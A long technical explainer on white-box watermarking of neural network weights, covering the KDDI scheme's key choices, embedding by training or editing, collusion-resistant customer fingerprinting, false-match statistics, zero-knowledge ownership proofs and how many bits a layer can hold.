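Spreading affects all the numbers in w in much the same way, so no group stands apart. Changing the scale of a direct key cannot give it this advantage. With entries of 24 and m = 5, a direct key would move 256 numbers by 0.21 each and leave the other 320 unchanged. In the unmarked network, a typical number in w was only about 0.08 from zero. The shift might not show in a histogram of individual weights, but anyone who averaged the filters first would have a good chance of picking out many of the marked numbers.

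A smaller change is also easier to undo by accident. If someone adds random noise to w, a direct projection changes by the noise in one number, while a random projection combines the noise from all 576 and changes about 24 times as much. With the projections from the KDDI experiment, the direct mark would withstand about six times as much noise as the random one. The KDDI papers tested only random-key marks for robustness, so they have no measurement to check this estimate against.

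He and colleagues found a similar trade-off within their own scheme. They tried two penalties on large weights, and in VGG-11 the stronger one kept the histogram closer to that of an unmarked network. The stronger penalty also left more bits wrong after further training in all four comparisons, for example 24.6% against 13.7% for 256 bits in MobileNet V2.

### The link with radio

The random key applies direct-sequence spread spectrum, an old idea from radio. The sender multiplies each bit by a long pseudorandom code, so that a weak signal covers a wide band of frequencies and resembles noise to anyone without the code. The receiver multiplies the received signal by the same code and sums the many small products, which gives a clearly positive or negative total.

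*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) describes how mobile networks used this method from the 1990s to let many phones transmit at the same time on the same frequencies. Each phone has its own code, nearly orthogonal to the others, and the base station separates the calls by correlating the combined signal with each code. In a watermarked network, each bit corresponds to a phone, its row of X to the phone's code, w to the shared band and the projection to the correlation. The method also resists jamming, because a jammer has to spread its limited power over the whole band. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the key has to disturb all of w to damage a random-key watermark.

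The idea came to neural networks from image and audio watermarking. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, recommended building an image's watermark from independent normal random numbers, which is also how each row of the KDDI random key is generated. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, added a faint pseudorandom sequence to music and detected it by correlation, without needing the original recording. A stronger sequence could be detected more reliably but was less secure and possibly audible, and setting the margin m in a network involves the same trade-off. They also warned that the detector and the recording must be perfectly aligned, so slight changes of speed can hide the mark. Reordering a network's channels has the same effect.

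Recent schemes for language models use variants of the same key. *LineageMark* assigns each bit its own group of weights and gives each weight a coefficient of +1 or −1. The groups don't overlap, so the rows of its key are exactly orthogonal. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly orthogonal secret vectors, but it projects the model's internal values for chosen inputs, rather than its weights, onto them.

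### What does the owner have to keep secret?

The matrix is the main secret. For 256 bits and 576 numbers, it has 147,456 entries, four times as many as the layer has weights. The code that Uchida and colleagues published saves the matrix to a file, which the owner needs in order to read the mark.

An owner can avoid storing the matrix by generating it from a seed, a short number that makes a pseudorandom generator produce the same sequence every time. Pagnotta and colleagues derive two seeds from a 512-bit secret key, one for the codes of +1s and −1s that spread the bits and one for an error-correcting code. *LineageMark* (2026) derives a separate seed for each candidate weight. The seed determines whether the weight is used, which bit it helps encode and whether its coefficient is +1 or −1.

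A seed has to be long enough that nobody can guess it. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the model could generate a matrix from each possible seed and look at the projections. They could recognise the right seed without knowing the message, because all 256 projections would be well away from zero, while a wrong seed would almost certainly give some that were close to zero.

The second secret is which layer holds the watermark. Nagai and colleagues say the owner should keep this location secret along with the matrix, and MPAI describes the layer as randomly selected. Hiding the layer adds little protection in a small network. The KDDI host has seven convolutional layers on its main path, so an attacker could try them all.

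Some schemes also secretly choose which weights within the layer to mark. He and colleagues arrange the weights of a VGG-11 layer in 576 rows of 128 and mark the 768 weights in six rows picked at random, out of about 5 × 10¹³ possible choices. They use these weights directly instead of averaging over filters, so the owner would have to undo any reordering of the filters before reading the mark. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) sets the weights at chosen positions to their marked values before training starts. Tartaglione, Grangetto and colleagues, in *Delving in the loss landscape to embed robust watermarks into neural networks*, also lock a subset of the weights to carry the mark. In the hash-based scheme of Yao and colleagues, the choice of weights is also a defence against forged claims.

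#### What if the histogram gives the positions away?

A direct key is too hard to guess, because there are about 10⁶⁷⁷ ways to assign 256 bits to different numbers out of 576. But an attacker can find the marked positions without guessing. The distorted histogram shows which layer is marked, and averaging that layer's filters shows which numbers are far from zero. Those numbers carry the bits, and their signs give the bit values, so only the order of the bits remains secret. The attacker can then push just those numbers back across zero and leave the rest of the layer alone, although the network may not work as well afterwards.

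A difference key hides more of the message than a direct key does. The attacker can see which 256 numbers were raised and which 256 were lowered, but not how they are paired, and there are about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible pairings. The attacker also can't tell which number in a pair has the 1 and which has the −1, and so can't read the bits. Erasing the bits is no harder than with a direct key, because setting all 512 numbers to the same value removes the difference within every pair.

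With a random key, an outsider has no special positions to find and cannot learn which directions carry the bits just by knowing the layer. The mark can still leave a statistical trace. By the estimates above, a typical number in w grew from about 0.08 to nearly 0.3 in the KDDI network. An outsider might notice this by averaging the filters and comparing the result with similar unmarked networks.

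## At what stage is the watermark embedded: training, fine-tuning or distillation?

In the experiments described so far, the KDDI researchers embedded the watermark while training the network from scratch. But an owner may want to mark a network that is already trained, perhaps because nobody planned a watermark at the start or because each customer's copy needs its own. Nagai and colleagues tried several ways to do this.

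### Editing the finished weights

One was the direct edit mentioned earlier, which made a finished network worse at its task. To embed 256 bits in a network already trained on CIFAR-10, with carrier vector $w_0$, Nagai and colleagues minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2+\lambda E_R(w)$$

The first term replaces the task loss and penalises any change to the original weights. The distances in this table are derived from the reported values of that term.

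| λ | Distance moved | Test error | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.04% | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 8.52% | 0.324 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10.57% | 0 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 13.00% | 0 |

No setting of λ embedded every bit without making the network less accurate. With λ at 1, the network made 48 more mistakes than before on the 10,000 test pictures, and 83 of the 256 bits were still wrong. With λ at 10, every bit was right, but the network made 253 more mistakes than before.

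A move of 1.82 is large, since $w_0$ has a length of only about 2, but size alone can't explain the damage. By the estimate in the previous section, embedding with a random key during training changes $w$ by about 7, and that network's test error was 7.97%. Training lets the rest of the network adjust to the mark, whereas direct editing leaves every other layer as it was. The distance term also penalizes changes equally in all directions, although a network's accuracy usually depends on some directions much more than others, and only the task loss captures this difference.

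### Three situations

Nagai and colleagues distinguish three situations in which someone might embed a mark while keeping a task loss:

| Situation | Starting weights | Data needed | Likely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-embed | Random | Labelled examples | An owner who plans the watermark from the start |
| Fine-tune-to-embed | A trained network's | Labelled examples, for the old task or a new one | An owner who marks an existing network, or each customer's copy separately |
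| Distill-to-embed | A trained network's | Examples without labels | A third party, such as a model shop, that marks the network for its owner |

In the third situation, the shop runs pictures through the trained network and records the probability it predicts for each class. The shop then trains the network to keep predicting those probabilities, while using the embedding loss to write the bits. This training starts from the network's own trained weights, unlike ordinary distillation, which loses the mark.

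To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers gave each network a second round of training, once with the embedding loss and once without.

| Second training | Test error, unmarked | Test error, marked | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, after CIFAR-10 | 7.66% | 7.70% | 0.000493 |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, after Caltech-101 | 7.93% | 7.94% | 0.000483 |
| Distillation on CIFAR-10, after CIFAR-10 | 7.86% | 7.75% | 0.000501 |

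Caltech-101 is a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object. The marked and unmarked networks differ by 4, 1 and 11 mistakes in 10,000, which is well within chance variation. The embedding losses are close to the 0.000476 reached by training from scratch, so the bits are embedded about as firmly. Both networks in the first and third rows have lower error rates than the original's 8.04% because of the extra training, not the watermark.

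In these tests, the second training run lasted as long as the first, and its step size started again at 0.1, after falling to 0.0008 by the end of the first. The weights could therefore change as freely as in a new training run, so the tests don't show that marking a finished network takes little computation.

### Does the result hold for other networks?

Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, repeated the KDDI method on three image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points in one and rose in the other two. However, they embedded only four bits, which is a very small watermark.

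Yao and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, from scratch on five datasets, using the original scheme and three successors: NeuralMark, their own hash-based method; GreedyMark, which puts the bits in weights selected for their importance; and VoteMark, which adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. All the marks were fully readable. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with an unmarked network, calculated from their results for the ten combinations of classifier and dataset.

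| Scheme | Average change (points) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDDI, 2017 | +0.07 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| NeuralMark | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GreedyMark | +0.04 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VoteMark | +0.14 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The rises are nearly as large as the falls, so most of these changes are probably ordinary variation between training runs. Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark alone on further image classifiers. Its worst result was with WideResNet-50, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 59.67% to 58.41%. That fall could be a real effect of the watermark, but it is the worst of several comparisons, and MobileNet-V3-L gained 0.69 points in the same test. On the whole, the KDDI finding has held up for marks that the maker embeds during training.

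### A different mark for each customer

An owner who wants to trace leaks has to mark every copy separately. Training each copy from scratch would take far too much computation, so Nagai and colleagues suggested fine-tuning instead. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) turned this suggestion into a full tracing scheme. It fine-tuned a trained network for only five passes through the data, at the low step size from the end of the original training. A wide residual network marked this way reached 92.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.99% after the same fine-tuning without a mark. Marking one copy took 2.6% of the original training time, so marking copies for 31 customers would take about 80% as long as training the network once.

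Giving each customer a separate mark lets customers collude by averaging the weights of their copies. The copies come from the same network and differ little, so the average still works well. Reading a KDDI watermark involves only multiplying and adding before the final threshold, so averaging the weights also averages the projections. Bits that two colluding customers share survive, but where their bits differ, the projections have opposite signs and the average takes the sign of the one larger in magnitude. The owner then reads a string that may not belong to any customer.

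DeepMarks deals with this by choosing the strings so that a mixture gives away who contributed to it.

#### How the codes work

The strings come from a balanced incomplete block design, a structure from combinatorics. It arranges v points into blocks of k points each, so that every pair of points occurs together in the same number of blocks. DeepMarks uses designs in which that number is one. There are v(v − 1)/2 pairs in total and each block contains k(k − 1)/2 of them, so the number of blocks is

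$$n=\frac{v(v-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

Each customer gets one block and a string of v bits, with a 0 at every point in the block and a 1 everywhere else. With seven points and blocks of three, there are strings for seven customers:

| Customer | Block | String |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
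| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

Chen and colleagues use this code as their example, but they print customer 4's second bit as 1, and it has to be 0 for the design to work.

To embed a string, DeepMarks turns each 1 into +1 and each 0 into −1, then mixes the seven values using a secret orthogonal matrix, a mixing the owner can later undo. It also replaces the cross-entropy in the embedding loss with the squared difference between the projections and their targets. This matters for tracing because cross-entropy keeps pushing a projection further from zero, so a customer whose copy had larger projections would dominate an average of several copies. With the squared difference, every copy ends up with scores close to +1 or −1.

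Now suppose customers 6 and 7 average their copies. The owner reads these scores:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Customer 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner counts a score as 1 only if it is above a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.85, and gets 1100000. A position is 1 only if all the colluders have a 1 there, so the zeros, at points 3 to 7, mark every point that lies in at least one colluder's block. The owner then looks for customers whose whole block lies among those points. Customers 1, 2 and 3 have point 1 in their blocks, and customers 4 and 5 have point 2, so only customers 6 and 7 remain as suspects.

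The same reasoning protects innocent customers in general. Two different blocks can share at most one point, because each pair of points occurs in only one block. The blocks of k − 1 colluders can therefore cover at most k − 1 of the k points in an innocent customer's block. At least one point is left uncovered, which clears that customer.

With blocks of three, the guarantee covers at most two colluders. If customers 5, 6 and 7 average their copies, their blocks cover every point except 1, so customer 4, who has points 2, 3 and 5, looks as guilty as they do.

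#### How well does tracing work?

For their main tests, Chen and colleagues used 31 points and blocks of six, which supports 31 customers and protects against up to five colluders. They simulated 1,000 random groups of colluders of each size. In groups of up to five, they identified every colluder and accused nobody else.

Chen and colleagues also had three customers average the marked layer of the wide residual network. The resulting network scored 92.14%, so averaging did not reduce its accuracy. DeepMarks identified the colluders every time, compared with 3.84% for a version that gave each customer an ordinary KDDI watermark. That comparison is rather unfair to the KDDI scheme, which has no procedure for tracing colluders, so Chen and colleagues picked at random among all the groups that could have produced the mixture.

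Larger customer lists need longer strings. By the formula above, 10,000 customers with protection against five colluders would need about 550 bits, almost as many as the 576 numbers in the KDDI carrier vector. Protection against ten would need about 1,050 bits. *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification* (2022) also judges DeepMarks unsuitable for very large numbers of customers because its codes ignore how customers are related.

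The guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of mixture. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) notes that the existing defences assume colluders average their weights. Colluders could instead combine parts of different copies, or take the largest or median value of each weight. The paper also points out that when several parties train a model together, one of them could pose as two or more to receive differently marked copies. A dishonest customer could presumably do the same.

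*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) replaces block designs with Tardos codes, which draw each customer's bits at random with a different bias at each position. An owner can also read the mark from the network's answers, and so identify the source of a leak before gaining access to the weights.

### Marking a finished model without retraining

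Fine-tuning every copy of a large language model takes a lot of computation, and several recent schemes have gone back to editing finished weights. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* combines the two methods for image classifiers. It adds a faint secret sequence to one layer's weights, then fine-tunes the network on its original data, at a tenth of the usual step size, to recover any lost accuracy. Unlike the KDDI edit, this lets the other layers adjust, but the owner still needs the training data.

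Other schemes embed the watermark without retraining. They avoid damaging the model mainly by choosing which weights to change. *EmMark* (2024) demonstrated this on compressed language models, scoring each weight by how much changing it would affect the model's quality.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, mark only the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). They expected changes to later layers to do more harm. Their method picks 50 rows at random and solves a set of linear equations for certain numbers in them, so that the marked rows, once rearranged with a secret key, give zero when multiplied by a matrix computed from other parts of the model. It then scales the solutions to resemble the original weights. In Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, the average score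 on ten tests was 65.56 before marking and 65.58 after, and no test's score changed by more than 0.32 points.

Guo and colleagues also offer a version with a different key for each customer. It adds noise to the unmarked positions so that colluders can't find the mark by comparing copies. In this version, individual test scores changed by up to 3.6 points, some up and some down, while the average stayed level or rose slightly. In the best setting, the researchers could still identify customers after eight of them had averaged their copies.

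*LineageMark* is closer to the KDDI method, since it also reads each bit from the sign of a projection. It first runs sample text through the model to find weights that matter to the model's behaviour but tolerate small changes, and it leaves out the highest-scoring directions to protect performance. If a bit's projection is already on the correct side of zero by a set margin, the weights stay as they are. Otherwise, the method divides the shortfall equally among the selected weights. Suppose a bit should be 1, its projection is −0.3, the margin is 0.5 and 1,000 weights are selected. The projection has to rise by 0.8, so each weight moves by only 0.0008.

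The KDDI edit had much less room because it put 256 bits into 576 numbers. With λ at 10, it moved a typical number by about 0.076, nearly as much as the number's original distance from zero. *LineageMark* usually embeds 32 bits and repeats them across many large weight matrices.

The average score of OPT-125M on three tests went from 47.51% to 47.50% after marking. Because the model is very small, this is weaker evidence that marking does no damage than the results for Llama3-8B. On one of the tests, WinoGrande, which offers two options per question, OPT-125M scored 50.36% before marking. That is about what guessing would achieve, so the test could hardly have shown any damage.

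Editing is also fast. On the larger OPT-1.3B, *LineageMark* took about 12 minutes to select the weights and 42 seconds to write the bits. *EditMark* (2025) embeds 32 bits in under 20 seconds, compared with 6,875 seconds for fine-tuning, though a verifier reads its mark from the model's answers instead of its weights.

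## How is the watermark read, and when is a match more than chance?

To check a suspect model, the verifier needs its weights, along with the owner's key matrix X, bit string b and the name of the marked layer. The check then has five steps:

1. Obtain the suspect model's weights and find the marked layer.
2. Rebuild the carrier vector w, with its numbers in the order used for embedding.
3. Multiply X by w to get one projection per bit.
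4. Read each bit from the sign of its projection.
5. Compare the result with b and count the matches.

The detection rate is the share of matching bits, or 1 minus the bit error rate (BER). For 256 bits and 576 numbers, the third step takes 147,456 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The verifier needs no training data and doesn't have to run the network. The second step needs the most care, because a marked network looks unmarked if the numbers are in the wrong order. This can happen because software libraries store the same layer in different orders, or because someone has shuffled the channels.

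### What do the unthresholded values add?

The fourth step keeps only the sign of each projection, but its size is also evidence of a watermark. With a random key, the soft bits of the marked KDDI network cluster near their target of 1, while those of an unmarked network are spread out. Nagai and colleagues could distinguish the two networks by a histogram, and suggested using the soft bits as a confidence score for damaged networks.

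One such score adds up the projections, after flipping the sign of those whose target bit is 0, and adjusts for the length of w:

$$S=\frac{1}{\|w\|\sqrt{T}}\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_j z_j$$

Here $s_j$ is +1 if bit j should be 1 and −1 if it should be 0. For an unmarked network and a normally distributed random key, S has a standard normal distribution, so it rarely goes above 3. The projections of about 7.6 in the KDDI network give a score of about 17.

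The score is most useful when a mark has become faint. By a standard result in statistics, if the damage acts like normally distributed noise, counting signs takes about 57% more bits to detect the same faint mark than adding up the values does. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* also tests a real-valued score. Its mark in DeepSeek-7B passed a threshold set for one false alarm in 100 million. Its mark in Mistral-7B narrowly missed that threshold but passed a lower one, set for one false alarm in a million.

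### Repairing a few lost bits

An owner who wants to recover a message, such as a customer's number, needs every bit to be right. An error-correcting code makes this possible by adding spare bits to the message. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote, which uses up two thirds of the payload. BCH codes, which Nagai and colleagues suggest for a mark with 2 wrong bits out of 256, need far fewer spare bits. A BCH code of 255 bits can correct any two errors and still carry 239 bits of message.

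Pagnotta and colleagues use a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which works with the unthresholded values. Its decoder treats a value near zero as unreliable and one far from zero as nearly certain, and searches for a message that fits them all. To weight the values, the decoder needs an estimate of the noise, so the owner also embeds 200 known bits and the verifier measures the noise on those. Half of the coded bits are redundant, so a 152-bit message takes 304 coded bits, plus the 200 known ones. The verifier also subtracts a stored copy of the unmarked weights before reading the watermark, a step the KDDI method doesn't require.

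Codes can repair only limited damage to a watermark, particularly if each bit is stored in a single weight. *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code* (2021) notes that pruning can erase more than half of the weights, too many for ordinary erasure-correcting codes. It instead uses codes in which every valid string has the same number of 1s.

Error correction doesn't strengthen the evidence that a watermark is present. A decoder can turn a partial match into a complete one, so the calculation of how likely a match is by chance should use the bits from before correction.

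### The coin-flip model

Every network, marked or not, gives some string of bits when multiplied by X. Li and colleagues point out that a designer can easily ensure that a marked network passes the test, but can't reduce the probability of a false detection to zero. The designer can only estimate that probability and make it acceptably small.

The usual estimate treats each bit of an unmarked network as a coin flip that matches b with probability one half. The number of matches K then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least k matches is

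$$P(K\ge k)=\frac{1}{2^T}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\binom{T}{i}$$

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) defines the p-value as the probability that unmarked content would score at least as high as the content under test. It is not the probability that the suspect model is unmarked, which also depends on the other evidence.

With 256 bits, an unmarked network matches 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

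| Matches out of 256 | Detection rate | Chance for an unmarked network |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 58.2% | 1 in 200 |
| 166 | 64.8% | 1.2 in a million |
| 184 | 71.9% | 0.9 in a million million |
| 205 | 80.1% | 2 in 10²³ |
| 256 | 100% | 1 in 10⁷⁷ |

The percentage of matching bits means little without the number of bits. With enough bits, chance alone would hardly ever produce a 65% match, even though more than a third of the bits are wrong. With 32 bits, an unmarked network would match at least 21 (66%) about once in 18 attempts. Pagnotta and colleagues, following earlier work, describe anything above 58% as reasonable proof. For their own 152-bit text, chance would produce such a match about once in 50 attempts. In their experiments, they required 90%.

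#### The 88.28% boundary

Yao and colleagues set a much stricter limit for NeuralMark. They state that with 256 bits, a forged key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reaching a detection rate of 88.28% or more. That is a common target in cryptography, where an attacker may make an enormous number of attempts.

The boundary is one bit too low for this claim. A rate of 88.28% corresponds to 226 matches out of 256, and the chance of 226 or more matches is about 2^−126.06, nearly four times the stated limit. The chance first drops below 2^−128 at 227 matches (88.67%), where it is about 2^−128.99. The paper's text requires a rate above the boundary, which would exclude 226 matches if the boundary is exactly 226/256, but its algorithm also accepts a rate equal to the boundary.

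The slip makes no practical difference, because both probabilities are far too small to matter in a dispute. The strictness of the limit does matter, because a damaged copy that still matches 205 bits would fail the test, even though an unmarked network would match at least that many only about twice in 10²³ attempts. A limit this high makes sense against someone who can try huge numbers of keys, but an owner who fixed one key in advance could accept a much lower limit.

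### When do the bits behave like coins?

If a suspect model is unrelated to the owner's key, and the owner drew every entry of X from a normal distribution with mean zero, each projection is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. This holds for any w that is not all zeros, so the binomial formula is exact even if the weights have a positive mean and all the target bits are 1.

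The formula is also exact for any key and weights if the owner chose each bit of b by tossing a fair coin. Yao and colleagues rely on this argument when they use a hash of the key as the bit string and assume that every hash is equally likely.

The KDDI researchers used an all-ones watermark, so they depended entirely on the randomness of the key. With their key, the unmarked network matched 120 of the 256 bits, only one standard deviation below the average. With other keys, an all-ones watermark can give badly misleading results.

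With a direct key, most of the bits match if most of the numbers in an unmarked network's w happen to be positive. *ActiveMark* (2025), which marks large image models, allows for such a bias by replacing one half with a general match probability r:

$$P(K\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{T}\binom{T}{i}r^i(1-r)^{T-i}$$

If r is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the chance of at least 166 matches rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. This formula still assumes that the bits are independent and all have the same r.

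Keys made of 0s and 1s are worse because their rows overlap heavily. Suppose the numbers in an unmarked layer are scattered evenly around zero. Their total will still be above or below zero by chance, which shifts all the projections in the same direction. The share of bits that read as 1 is then about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so an unmarked network would pass a 65% threshold for an all-ones watermark about a third of the time.

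The reading rule also counts a projection of exactly zero as a 1, so a layer whose weights are all zero would match an all-ones watermark perfectly. Checking the unthresholded values would reveal this, because every soft bit would be 0.5. Choosing b at random avoids all of these problems and has no drawback for the owner.

Overlap between the rows of a random key matters much less. If an owner applied one fixed key of 256 rows of 576 numbers to many unmarked networks, the slight overlaps would typically raise or lower the standard deviation of the number of matches by about 2% from the formula's prediction. Repeated rows would be more serious. If a faulty generator produced every row twice, an all-ones watermark of 256 bits would have only 128 independent bits, and the chance of at least 166 matches would be about 1 in 2,000.

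### What if someone tries many keys, layers or models?

The figures so far are for one key, one layer and one suspect model. An owner who searches a public site for stolen copies makes many comparisons, and each is another opportunity for a false match. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, correct for this when they compare a leaked model with the identifiers of N distributed copies. If one comparison has a false-match probability of p, the chance of at least one false match in N independent comparisons is

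$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 customers' keys on ten layers of each of 100 models, a million comparisons in total. If a layer passes when at least 166 of the 256 bits match, there is a 69% chance that at least one unmarked layer will pass. Raising the threshold to 184 lowers that chance to about one in a million. An intact mark would match all 256 bits, so it would still be easy to distinguish from chance in a search of this size.

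The chance of a coincidental match also depends on the unit compared. Fernandez and colleagues encode each customer's identifier in bytes, and an unmarked model matches a given byte with a probability of 1 in 256. They report p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ even in some tests where only about half of the bytes were right.

The correction works only if the verifier knows how many attempts the claimant made. A dishonest claimant could try millions of keys in private and present the best one. *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for spiking neural networks (which pass signals as pulses), therefore requires the owner to publish a timestamped commitment to the key before releasing the model. A commitment can be a hash of the key, which reveals nothing useful about the key but prevents the owner from changing it later. In a dispute, the claimant must show that the committed key passes the test.

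### Testing the threshold on unmarked models

Experiments can check whether unmarked models behave as the formula predicts. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (*SoK*, 2021) compared eleven watermarking schemes and found that none of the original papers gave a usable method for setting a threshold. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys of 100 bits and tried them on unmarked image classifiers, 30 trained on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They then fitted a normal curve to the number of matches and set the threshold at a false-match probability of 5%.

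For the KDDI scheme, the thresholds were 57.98% on CIFAR-10 and 58.17% on ImageNet, close to the 58.2% that a normal curve gives for 100 fair coin flips. The coin-flip model would have failed for some of the other schemes. Blackmarks, a black-box scheme that carries several bits, needed thresholds of 62% and 81% because unmarked models often gave the expected answers to its secret pictures. Lukas and colleagues conclude that owners need to set a threshold for their own model and dataset.

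A low match rate can also be good evidence if chance matches are rare enough. *ChainMarks* (2025), another black-box scheme, accepts an ownership claim when the model gives the prearranged answers to 14 of 100 secret inputs.

Tests like these can't measure very small probabilities directly. The 30 CIFAR-10 models and 100 keys make 3,000 pairs, which is enough to find a 5% threshold but far too few to estimate a probability of one in a million. Even much larger tests become unreliable when false matches are rare. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports 36,000 trials per dataset on unmarked models and wrong keys, for classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. At a predicted false-match rate of 0.935%, the measured rates on two datasets were 0.925% and 0.966%. At a predicted 0.029%, they were 0.014% and 0.042%, or about 5 and 15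 false matches, against a predicted 10.

To go further, a tester has to assume a shape for the tail. *ShapeMark* (2026), a watermark for AI-generated pictures, sets a threshold for one false alarm in a million by fitting a curve to the highest scores among 10,000 unmarked pictures. It recommends using more samples, or checking the fit on fresh ones, before anyone relies on such a threshold. When the KDDI scheme's key or bit string is properly random, the binomial formula gives the tail exactly, so testers don't have to assume its shape and only need to confirm that nothing has gone wrong.

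A verifier can run one such test on the suspect model itself. Reading the watermark is fast, so the verifier can draw thousands of new keys the same way the owner's key was drawn and count the matches for each. If the counts don't scatter around 128 with a standard deviation of about 8, the coin-flip model is wrong for that kind of key and that layer.

### Showing a match without revealing the key

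The check described so far requires the owner to hand over X, b and the name of the layer. Anyone who learns them can push the projections back across zero and remove the mark from their copy. In a lawsuit, several parties may need to see them, and the owner can then no longer trust the same key to protect other copies. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) warns that disclosure also makes forgery possible.

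*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a watermark matches. This cryptographic method convinces someone that a calculation on secret inputs gave a certain result without revealing those inputs. The paper applies it to a 32-bit DeepSigns mark. The suspect model and the highest acceptable bit error rate (BER) are public, while the projection matrix, the bit string, the choice of layer and the secret inputs fed to the network during reading stay private.

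The owner first expresses the reading procedure as a fixed series of additions and multiplications. This procedure runs the secret inputs through the network as far as the marked layer, averages the values there, multiplies them by the matrix, applies the sigmoid and the threshold, and compares the resulting bits with the watermark. It outputs 1 if the bit error rate (BER) is low enough and 0 otherwise. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the researchers scale up the decimals and drop any remaining fraction. They also replace the sigmoid with a polynomial.

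A trusted party then runs a one-time setup that produces two files, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The owner makes a single proof, which anyone with the second file can check without further contact with the owner. Sheybani and colleagues measured the costs on a desktop computer for two small networks:

| | Fully connected network for handwritten digits | Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 |
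|---|---|---|
| Setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| File for making proofs | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| File for checking proofs | 16 MB | 35 KB |

In both cases the mark was in the first hidden layer. Proving a mark in a deeper layer would take more computation, because the calculation would have to include more of the network. A KDDI mark should avoid this extra computation, since it can be read without running the network. Reading it takes 147,456 multiplications, far fewer than the roughly two million needed to multiply two 128 × 128 matrices, a calculation the researchers could prove in 19 seconds.

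Anyone who kept the secret random numbers used in the proof's setup could produce false proofs. Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the owner follows the protocol honestly, but an owner in a lawsuit may have a reason to cheat. The proof shows that the claimant has some key and some string that match the model, but the verifier can't tell whether the claimant made them up afterwards. All 32 bits match by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and a computer can try that many keys. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the proof to show that the hidden key and string match a commitment published before the model's release.

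## How many bits can one layer hold?

Under the original KDDI scheme, a layer whose carrier vector has M numbers can hold nearly 2M bits. Most of the experiments so far embedded far fewer, with 256 bits in 576 numbers. To find the limit, Uchida and colleagues trained new networks with longer watermarks in each of three layers, and Nagai and colleagues later published the bit error rates. A survey by Li and colleagues adds results for 4,096 bits.

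| Bits | BER, M = 576 | BER, M = 1,152 | BER, M = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 29% | 26% | 0 |

Nagai and colleagues advise owners to embed fewer bits than there are numbers in w, because they say the problem otherwise becomes overdetermined. Yet in their own experiments they exceeded this limit and still read every bit, with 1,024 bits in 576 numbers and 2,048 in 1,152.

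A KDDI bit fixes only the sign of a projection, which is a much weaker condition than fixing its exact value. The advice would be right if each bit fixed an exact value, because M numbers can satisfy only M independent equations. DeepMarks, the scheme for tracing leaks, aims for exact values of +1 and −1, so its limit is M. Its 1,050-bit code for ten colluders would therefore not fit in a layer with 576 numbers.

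Even with the KDDI scheme, there is a reason to embed fewer than M bits. In the smallest layer, increasing the mark from 512 to 1,024 bits raised the embedding loss from 0.0008 to 0.067. If these losses are averages per bit, the typical projection fell from about 7.1 to 2.7, so a much smaller change to the weights would flip a bit.

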